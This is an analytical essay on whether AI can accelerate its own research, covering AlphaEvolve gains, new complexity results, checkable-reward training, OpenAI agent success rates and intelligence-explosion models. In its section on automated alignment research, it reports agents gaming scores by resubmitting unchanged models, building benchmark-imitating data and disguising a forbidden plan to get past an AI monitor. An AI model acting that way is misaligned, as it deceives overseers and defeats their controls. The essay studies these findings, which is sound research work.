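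Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the system's first year, reports gains for whole models. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and the model's quality also improved. Schrödinger, a company in computational materials and life sciences, made its machine-learned force fields, which estimate the forces between atoms, about four times faster to train and run. Experts had probably tuned both companies' training code less than Gemini's, which would leave more room for improvement. For frontier models, the relevant figure would be how much AlphaEvolve now saves on code that specialists have already optimised, but the update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. It does report that Google engineers regularly use AlphaEvolve to help design the company's next AI chips, and that in two days the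 system found better rules for managing a cache, a small store of fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months.

### Why a better exponent may save nothing

In October 2026, theoretical computer scientists announced faster algorithms for two classic problems. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. For decades nobody could lower either exponent, and many researchers assumed nobody ever would. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the central algorithm without human input while working on a cryptography problem, and the two researchers simplified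 and extended it.

For a list of a billion numbers, the textbook 3SUM method takes about 10¹⁸ steps. The new exponent reduces this to (10⁹)¹·⁹⁹⁹², or about 9.84 × 10¹⁷ steps, a speed-up of 1.7%. For shortest paths in a network of a million points, the speed-up is 0.7%. Both savings grow with input size, but extremely slowly.

The table also includes a result from August. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best known exponent for multiplying large matrices. AlphaEvolve supplied about 40% of the reduction, and the rest came from the team's own optimisation method.

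| Problem | Old exponent | New exponent | Example size | Theoretical speed-up | Size at which speed doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | 10⁹ numbers | 1.7% | about 10³⁷⁶ |
| All-pairs shortest paths | 3 | 2.9995 | 10⁶ points | 0.7% | about 10⁶⁰² |
| Matrix multiplication | 2.371339 | 2.371177 | 10⁶ rows | 0.2% | about 10¹⁸⁵⁸ |

For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

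Even these tiny speed-ups depend on the old and new methods having the same constant factor, the fixed number that multiplies the power of *n*. If the new 3SUM method had a constant only ten times as large, it would not match the old one until the list contained 10¹²⁵⁰ numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the actual constants "enormous" and the algorithms "potentially impractical in their current form". The simplest version of their main theorem applies only to matrices with at least 4¹⁸ rows, or about 69 billion. They expect better exponents and already have one of 1.998 for a randomised version of 3SUM, which would raise the theoretical speed-up at a billion numbers to about 4%.

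The result matters a great deal to theorists because they had linked dozens of other problems to 3SUM and shortest paths, so a faster method for either gives faster methods for many of the others. But neither problem accounts for a significant share of the computation in training a language model.

Theoretically faster ways to multiply matrices exist, but AI chips still use the usual method. Its exponent is 3, meaning that the number of operations grows with the cube of the matrix size. Going by the exponents alone, the best known method should multiply two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns over 300 times faster. However, the methods with the lowest exponents have enormous constant factors and would suit the hardware badly. AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster without lowering the exponent, by finding a better tiling, which arranged the same arithmetic to suit the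 chip.

### Attention without the hardness assumption

Attention compares every token, or piece of text, with every other one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2023) proved that attention's running time must grow quadratically with the length of the text unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. SETH holds that for a general version of 3-SAT, with conditions of any length, no algorithm is substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. SETH implies the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, so when AI refuted the ordinary version in October 2026, it also refuted SETH.

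Alman and Song's *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* had used SETH to determine when a faster method was possible. For short vectors, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, this depended on the size of the numbers in the attention calculation. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, by Gupta, Huang and colleagues, gives the condition as numbers that grow more slowly than √(log *n*), where *n* is the number of tokens. The fast methods for small numbers still work, but the argument that nothing similar can work for larger numbers no longer has support.

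Losing that argument does not produce a faster method for attention. The proofs showed how to turn a fast algorithm for attention into a fast algorithm for the logic problem, but they don't show how to turn the new, faster algorithm for the logic problem into one for attention. The same is true of 3SUM. Theorists had shown that finding three points on a line among *n* points is at least as hard as 3SUM, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that their algorithm does not solve that problem faster. They also found that their result undermines part of a proof about updating attention when its inputs change. That proof had shown that an existing method was the best possible, and it now needs a new assumption.

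Their algorithm multiplies two long, thin matrices and computes only selected entries of the result, much as attention in some language models compares only selected pairs of tokens. But it saves computation only if the long side is at least about the 8.3rd power of the short side. With 128 numbers per token, a common size in language models, the text would have to be around 3 × 10¹⁷ tokens long.

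AI developers had also long used fast approximations, which were compatible with SETH because it ruled out only fast methods with guaranteed accuracy on every input. A fast and accurate method would still be valuable, particularly for long texts. In a standard transformer whose layers are 12,000 numbers wide, comparing tokens takes about a ninth as much arithmetic as everything else when the text is 8,000 tokens long, so eliminating the comparisons would save a tenth of the total. At about 72,000 tokens, the two amounts are equal, and the saving would be half.

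### How far exact speed-ups can go

Proofs can verify that faster code still does the same job. When AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in one of Google's chips, the change had to pass a check that the circuit still gave correct results. As AI gets better at proofs, engineers could adopt many more such changes without reading each one. A Gödel machine could realistically prove that new code gives the same output in fewer steps, because that is a precise statement.

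But speed-ups that leave the result unchanged are limited. Suppose a training run uses 40% of the arithmetic its chips could perform at full speed. Perfect kernels and scheduling would make the same calculation at most 2.5 times faster, which equals about six months of progress at the rate Chan and colleagues use. To go faster than that, the lab needs new chips or a calculation with less arithmetic.

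Some of that reduction could come from a better exact algorithm, if AI found one that worked at practical sizes. Otherwise the lab has to change what it computes, by using a different network design, different data or a different training method. Mathematics can suggest such changes, but they produce a different model, so a proof that two programs give the same output no longer helps. Researchers have to train the new model and see whether it is better.

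## Does skill at proving theorems carry over to AI research?

New theorems have so far saved little of the computation used to train AI, but skill at proving them could matter more. Practice at proofs might make a model a better AI researcher, much as studying mathematics helps a physicist. A lab might instead apply the same training method directly to research tasks, in which case success in mathematics shows only that the method is powerful. Yudkowsky's argument relies only on the method carrying over. In both cases, much depends on what the method requires.

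### Learning from a checker

Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards starts with a model that has finished pretraining and can already solve some problems some of the time. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The model receives a problem, such as a theorem to prove, and writes several attempts, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
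3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's own reward. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the network so that the steps in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the steps in the others less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Nobody has to show the model a correct proof or point out which step led to success. Over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to produce passing attempts, such as trying a small case first or abandoning a hopeless approach, become more common.

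If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. When the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. That is 90% for a problem the model solves a quarter of the time, but only about 8% for one it solves once in a hundred tries. Labs therefore need problems near the limit of the model's ability. As the model improves, it begins to solve some problems that used to be out of reach, and training can move on to them.

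### Why Lean works so well as a checker

On hard problems, even a small error rate in the grader can ruin the training. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, and the grader wrongly accepts 1% of the incorrect ones. A thousand attempts then yield one correct proof and about ten incorrect ones that earn the reward, so the model would mostly learn to write incorrect proofs that convince the grader.

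Proofs in ordinary prose are vulnerable to this problem because even experts miss mistakes, such as sign errors, that would make Lean reject a proof. The day after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in October, it withdrew three because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

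Lean can also check proofs without an answer key, including proofs no human has seen. In contest mathematics, a program can compare the model's final number with the known answer, but open problems have no known answer, and a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Lean can also check each lemma, or intermediate result, separately, so a model can earn rewards long before it finishes a long proof. And it gives the same result every time, which experiments rarely do.

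Lean still cannot catch a badly stated theorem. If a theorem's assumptions accidentally contradict each other, it is easy to prove, because anything follows from a contradiction, but the proof is worthless. A model trained on many such statements would get better at finding mistakes in the problem set.

### Which research tasks a program can check

Few tasks in AI research have a checker as good as Lean, but some come close. The times below are rough.

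| Task | What a program can measure | Time to a result | What the measurement misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | Running time, and whether the output is still correct | Seconds to minutes | How much the whole training run gains |
| Lowering a small model's loss | Loss on text outside the training data | Minutes to hours | Whether the gain survives at full size |
| Debugging a training run | Whether the fault comes back | Minutes to days | Whether the fix removed the cause or hid the symptom |
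| Choosing which experiment gets scarce compute | The result of the chosen experiment | Days to months | What the rejected experiments would have found |
| Judging whether a result matters | Very little | Years, if ever | Whether it changes what other researchers can do |

Writing kernels is the part of AI research most like proving theorems, which is why AlphaEvolve and its successors did well at it. Debugging is harder to practise because, although a program can usually check whether a run still crashes, an agent may have to work for hours before it gets that single bit of feedback. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

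A lab that can test only a few of its ideas can't tell much from its records about whether it chose the right ones. If it has twenty promising ideas and enough compute for two full-size trials, it finds out how good the two it tests are and learns nothing about the other eighteen.

Researchers can partly get around this by having a model predict the results of many experiments that need little compute before anyone runs them. A program can then score the predictions, which makes one part of research judgement checkable. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI is already more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. However, a model trained on this task learns about experiments small enough to run in bulk, whereas the choices that matter most to a lab concern experiments that need a lot of compute.

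### Success rates at OpenAI

If checkability were all that mattered, AI agents would do best on the tasks near the top of the table. Figures from inside OpenAI show a messier pattern. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. The news site EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

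| Task | Period | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August – 18 October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 1 August – 18 October 2026 | 25% |

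Programs can test serving code fairly well by comparing its output with a reference and timing it. Spotting trouble in a training run seems to take more judgement, yet the agents succeeded at it three times as often as they did with serving code, possibly because serving code has to fit into a large existing system spread over many machines, while many monitoring tasks may involve little more than reading graphs. Labs can more easily train models on tasks that programs can check, but those tasks can still be hard.

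OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure capability alone. The results on longer tasks suggest that this selection is important. If agents failed at a steady rate per hour of work, a 46% success rate on one task would imply about 21% on a task twice as long, but the actual rate was 35%. Either long tasks are not much harder than short ones, or researchers are selective about which long tasks they delegate.

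A task can also count as successful when a human helped. In OpenAI's previous report, from September and covering January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

### Research with a score to raise

A cleaner test of research ability is to give agents a whole problem and a score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) did this for ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help).

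Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read what the others had tried, chose a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

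The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 had closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The evaluator also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

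The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its success is measured. All ten also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gains did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, so using several was essential.

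For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. But the conditions favored the agents, who got roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure, while the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, never saw a score and could not revise. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the chosen method is. And the bar was low on three of the seven failures, where no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities.

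Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were about the same. They take this as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But when agents get 150 attempts of half an hour each, a bad first idea wastes little time. The same agents might need much more guidance if each attempt took three months.

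The agents also didn't need much originality. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one published approach. When a further run accepted only novel proposals, the winning method scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate test of the model's behaviour in open-ended conversations, that method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

The agents sometimes tried to raise their score without making a real improvement. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents built training data to imitate the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the monitor wouldn't recognize it. Misunderstanding may be a bigger problem than cheating. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes cases in which agents raised a metric but missed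 the purpose of the research task, and independent reruns tended to fail in the same way.

One part of the study comes close to a step of recursive self-improvement. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full process, had closed 72%. The comparison favours Sonnet's version because Sonnet had been trying to raise the score on that audit. Sonnet still did useful training work on a stronger model, but the work improved Opus's behaviour rather than its research ability, so it would not by itself speed up the next round of improvement.

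*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment in which agents also outperformed human researchers. The task was to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and a program could again score the attempts.

### Research without a score

Somebody has to judge whether an idea is good when no benchmark can settle it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them from 1 to 5. A model then had to identify which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

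The ratings were unreliable. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The final benchmark therefore uses only pairs of proposals that one researcher, after a discussion, had rated with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time.

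The best of 19 models, Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time. The rest, including newer models such as Opus 5 and Kimi K3, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Even 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models guessed at random, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them got 55 or more of the 92 pairs right. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned more, and rose similarly when it rated one proposal at a time, which would be a surprising coincidence if it were only guessing.

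Some of the errors look fixable. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. But when models saw examples of the researchers' past choices, they often picked up shallow rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

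A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used few tokens and could not search the web. In the commenter's view, neither the researchers nor the model had given a considered opinion. *TASTE* also measures what experts prefer, which can differ from what works. Nobody carried out the projects in the 92 pairs, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

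For training, the low agreement between experts is a bigger obstacle than the models' low scores. A lab can train a model to match expert preferences, but if two experts agree only slightly more often than chance, most of the training signal is noise. Researchers can reduce the noise through discussion and filtering, as Baig and colleagues did, but their method took several people's time to produce 92 examples, while Lean can check that many short proofs in minutes.

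Poor judgement may also be hard to notice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them, because people may miss mistakes in work that is hard to check. A lab that lets agents set its research agenda could miss their mistakes in the same way. It would eventually see failed projects slow its progress, but nobody would know what a better agenda would have achieved.

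### Doubts about the leap from mathematics

In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski thinks that mathematics is a poor guide to intelligence in general, and he cites earlier attempts to run human affairs by axioms. The Prussian legal code of 1794, for example, tried to cover every possible situation in more than 17,000 articles. It left its technical terms undefined and gave no answer in many cases, so judges had to rely on their own interpretation. Kucharski sees a similar limit in programming. Running the code for a statistical model does not show whether the model's assumptions are defensible, so the person who builds it has to decide.

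His examples are good evidence that people cannot use formal rules to decide what they should want. This limitation matters less in AI research, because a lab that wants a lower loss or a faster kernel has already chosen its goal. The lab will face the problem again when it has to decide whether a benchmark still measures something useful, but AI could help it make a lot of progress before then.

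The mathematician Daniel Litt said in an interview with the research group Epoch AI, recorded before the major proofs of 2026, that AI models' ability was uneven even within mathematics. He said they were strong on inequalities, where writing code helps and training data is easier to generate, but weak in number theory and algebraic geometry, where they mostly looked for a close match in the literature and then added a step or two. If skill carried over so poorly between branches of mathematics, it was hard to expect much of it to carry over to a different subject.

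That weakness did not last, since the Riemann hypothesis is a problem in number theory. Litt had thought the main obstacle was the length of the work, in mathematics as in other fields. Models could not do anything that takes a person six months, and he thought that once they could complete software engineering projects of that length, good mathematical research might follow. By the same reasoning, an AI that can carry out a long mathematical project should be able to carry out a long engineering project. OpenAI's figures make this doubtful. In the month that the company released 722 mathematical manuscripts, its agents failed about two thirds of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, though the agents were not necessarily running on the model that produced the manuscripts.

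Some people on AI forums also object that a machine can make a lot of progress on many mathematical problems through routine symbol manipulation, once the problems are in the right form. An AI that excels at this may not be good at inventing new concepts. On this view, an AI that invented an idea mathematicians then adopted would be better evidence of general intelligence than one that proved a famous theorem.

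The proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly fits this objection, because it is enormous and a mathematician chose its direction. But Claude also suggested steps that astonished its human partner, and those are hard to describe as grinding. Even if the objection is right about mathematics, grinding may be enough for much of AI research. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study mostly varied a familiar method until the score went up, and they still produced better-behaved models.

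A broader worry is that AI will keep improving quickly at tasks that a program can check while making little progress on open-ended ones. The results on research proposals fit this pattern. Models improved greatly at proofs during 2026, but only Fable 5 beat chance at picking the better proposal, and only narrowly. If the gap keeps growing, labs will have more and more candidate improvements to test, and their researchers will spend more of their time choosing between them.

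### Why AI research might be an exception

Chan and colleagues reply that AI research may be easier to automate than most other work because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. An agent can change some code, run it and see within hours whether the change helped, while a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. AI companies also have unmatched data on their own working methods, which they can turn into training tasks. But Chan and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman in general.

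This reply is strong for research tasks near the top of the table and weak for those at the bottom. AI probably also looks worse at judgement in safety research than it would in research that makes models more capable. A proposed training method can at least be tested by whether it lowers the loss or raises a benchmark score, but there is often no comparable test for proposals about the risks of future systems.

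Another argument for carry-over is that benchmark scores move together. A model that outscores other models in one field usually does well in others too, which is why Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If a common ability underlies all the scores, progress in mathematics should also be a sign of progress in research.

But scores in mathematics, coding and science could also rise together without any carry-over, because labs add more compute and more training tasks in all three every year. To test this, a lab could train one copy of a model only on proofs and another on an equal amount of unrelated work, then compare how well they do AI research. If the copy trained on proofs did better, mathematical skill would be carrying over.

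The index also covers only what benchmarks can measure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The most direct evidence on research judgement comes from people who use these agents every day. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. These are a few people's recollections of two models, and "helped" could mean many things, but pretraining ideas are among the hardest in AI research to check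 with few resources. One of the researchers had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

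## When does feedback speed progress up, and when does it fade?

Suppose human researchers do lose their advantage in ideas, and AI takes over all of AI research. Each software improvement would then add to the research workforce, because the same chips could do more work. It would also leave fewer easy improvements to find. Progress would accelerate if the workforce grew fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, and fade if it didn't. Most attempts to work out which would happen start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

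### Jones's equation

Applied to AI software, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

*A* is software efficiency, so it doubles when a lab can get the same result with half the computation. The left side, dA/dt, is how fast *A* is rising. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Two researchers may have the same idea or get in each other's way, so λ is normally between 0 and 1. If it is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

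The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI labs have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

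With a fixed number of researchers, growth keeps slowing. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29%. Steady growth therefore requires ever more research effort, and Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have followed this pattern.

### When AI supplies the labour

AI could break the pattern because better software also enlarges the workforce. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, *C*. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so:

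L = C × A

Putting this into the growth rate gives:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Since *C* is fixed, only the last term changes. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as *A* rises, and progress fades. If they are equal, *A* grows exponentially.

The condition for feedback to speed progress up is usually r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. When cumulative research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. If AI is the workforce, research labour also doubles r times. If r is 1.5, one doubling of effort produces more than enough labour for the next doubling, but if r is 0.8, it produces slightly too little.

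In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord uses r not for the returns to research effort but for the exponent of *A* in the equation for dA/dt after the substitution, which is 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r pass 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the returns to research effort are 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

In that case, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 15%, because 2^0.2 is 1.15. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, each doubling lowers it by about 7%. The table shows ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, assuming the first takes six months.

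| Workforce | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| AI, λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 (r = 0.8) | 6 months | 7.9 months | 11.2 months | 7 years |
| Fixed number of people, β = 0.5 | 6 months | 24 months | 136 months | 37 years |

A feedback loop can speed progress up considerably even if it fades. With r at 0.8, AI researchers would finish in 7 years what a fixed human staff would take 37 years to do, although real labs also keep hiring people.

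The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is again 1.5, yet each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by 7% instead of 15%.

### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β. When software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, both measured in doublings per year. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r is 1.5.

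The most widely used estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which covers language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. They measured research effort by counting each field's papers in OpenAlex, a database of research publications, and measured efficiency using existing estimates of how fast each field's software had improved. Their central values of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9.

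Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on compute since late 2022. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and compute spending 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models improved about threefold. Compute made up roughly two thirds of the research budget, so they gave it two thirds of the weight. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

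Tadepalli looks mainly at the cost of running AI rather than training it, because running costs determine how many AI researchers a lab can run. At a given level of performance, AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff at AI labs grows about 2.4-fold, so r is 1.07. Tadepalli also lists older estimates, including Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

| What the estimate covers | Central value of r | Range |
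|---|---|---|
| Language models, effort measured by papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, effort measured by papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, effort measured by papers | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models, effort measured by OpenAI's staff and compute | about 0.96 | none given |
| Mainly the cost of running AI, effort measured by lab staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
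| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1. Chess has the lowest estimate. It also has the best data on results, because ratings show how strong the programs were each year. For each of the three fields of AI, Ho and Whitfill had only a single average rate of improvement, so they had to assume that progress had been steady. They think reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped progress up.

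Counting papers also misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, transformers use residual connections, which let information skip layers of the network, an idea that owes a lot to computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including all the relevant academic research would raise r, since research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in the labs.

Other errors probably push the estimates up. Chan and colleagues point out that some apparent software progress depends on having more chips, so r could be lower in a loop with a fixed chip supply. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if experiments need compute as well as labour, all their estimates could fall by a factor of three, to below 1.

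Tadepalli found that the biggest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. The four estimates behind the central figure range from 9% a year, counting only improvements that work equally well at every scale, to more than threefold a year. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, and 49% of them produced a software intelligence explosion. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced one, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on which input ranges one considers plausible.

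When r is close to 1, it makes little practical difference whether it is above or below 1. If λ is 0.6, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would leave the growth rate about 31% higher than at the start with an r of 1.07, and about 16% lower with an r of 0.96. Neither would look much like an explosion, but an r of 1.89 would be very different.

### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They averaged the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency, so nine doublings would take 17 months. The growth rate becomes ten times higher after about 8.5 doublings, when a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

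An exponent of λ = 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated effort should make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill admit this is unrealistic. They say their data do not allow reliable separate estimates of λ and β, but hope the ratio is still about right.

The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but the 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays at its average of 1.39 and λ is 1, the highest value that makes sense in Jones's model, a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If λ is 0.6, it takes about three years, which is still extraordinarily fast.

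The calculation also assumes that r stays the same while software becomes about 360 times as efficient, compared with a gain of about 700 times since GPT-2. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the sudden jump in labour when AI takes over. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would fill a researcher's working day, so the chips could supply the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low. For a lab with 2,000 human researchers, adding 20 million would be a ten-thousandfold increase. With λ at 0.6, Jones's equation implies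 that progress would immediately become 250 times as fast.

This is hard to believe, and it points to a weakness in the equation, which doesn't limit how much research can happen at once. Ho and Whitfill note that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries have to come before others. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on anything like a ten-thousandfold jump.

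Another doubtful assumption is that having more AI researchers can make up for their being less able. Tadepalli points out that, under Jones's equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill likewise doubt that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would achieve much. If ability matters more than numbers, smarter AI could speed up research by more than the equation implies, but a lab that made its AI cheaper without making it smarter would gain less.

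### While people still do part of the work

AI still does only part of the research, so doubling its efficiency does not double the workforce. Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. With that value, they calculate that the loop keeps accelerating only if doubling efficiency makes research at least twice as productive.

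Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain an acceleration, research productivity would have to rise by about 15% for each point. Based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimate that it has risen by about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research only about one and a half times as productive. By this measure the loop cannot yet sustain an acceleration, but the 9% figure is very rough, and they think it has been increasing.

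Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model training it is good at until little is left to improve there, just as AlphaEvolve could gain little more by tuning the same kernel again. During a spurt, an observer could easily conclude that r was well above 1 and would stay there.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

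If r stays above 1, the equation eventually gives an impossible answer. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so even infinitely many doublings would take a finite time. Efficiency would become infinite after 19 months, two months after the tenfold speed-up. Mathematicians call this point a singularity, and on a graph the curve approaches a vertical line there.

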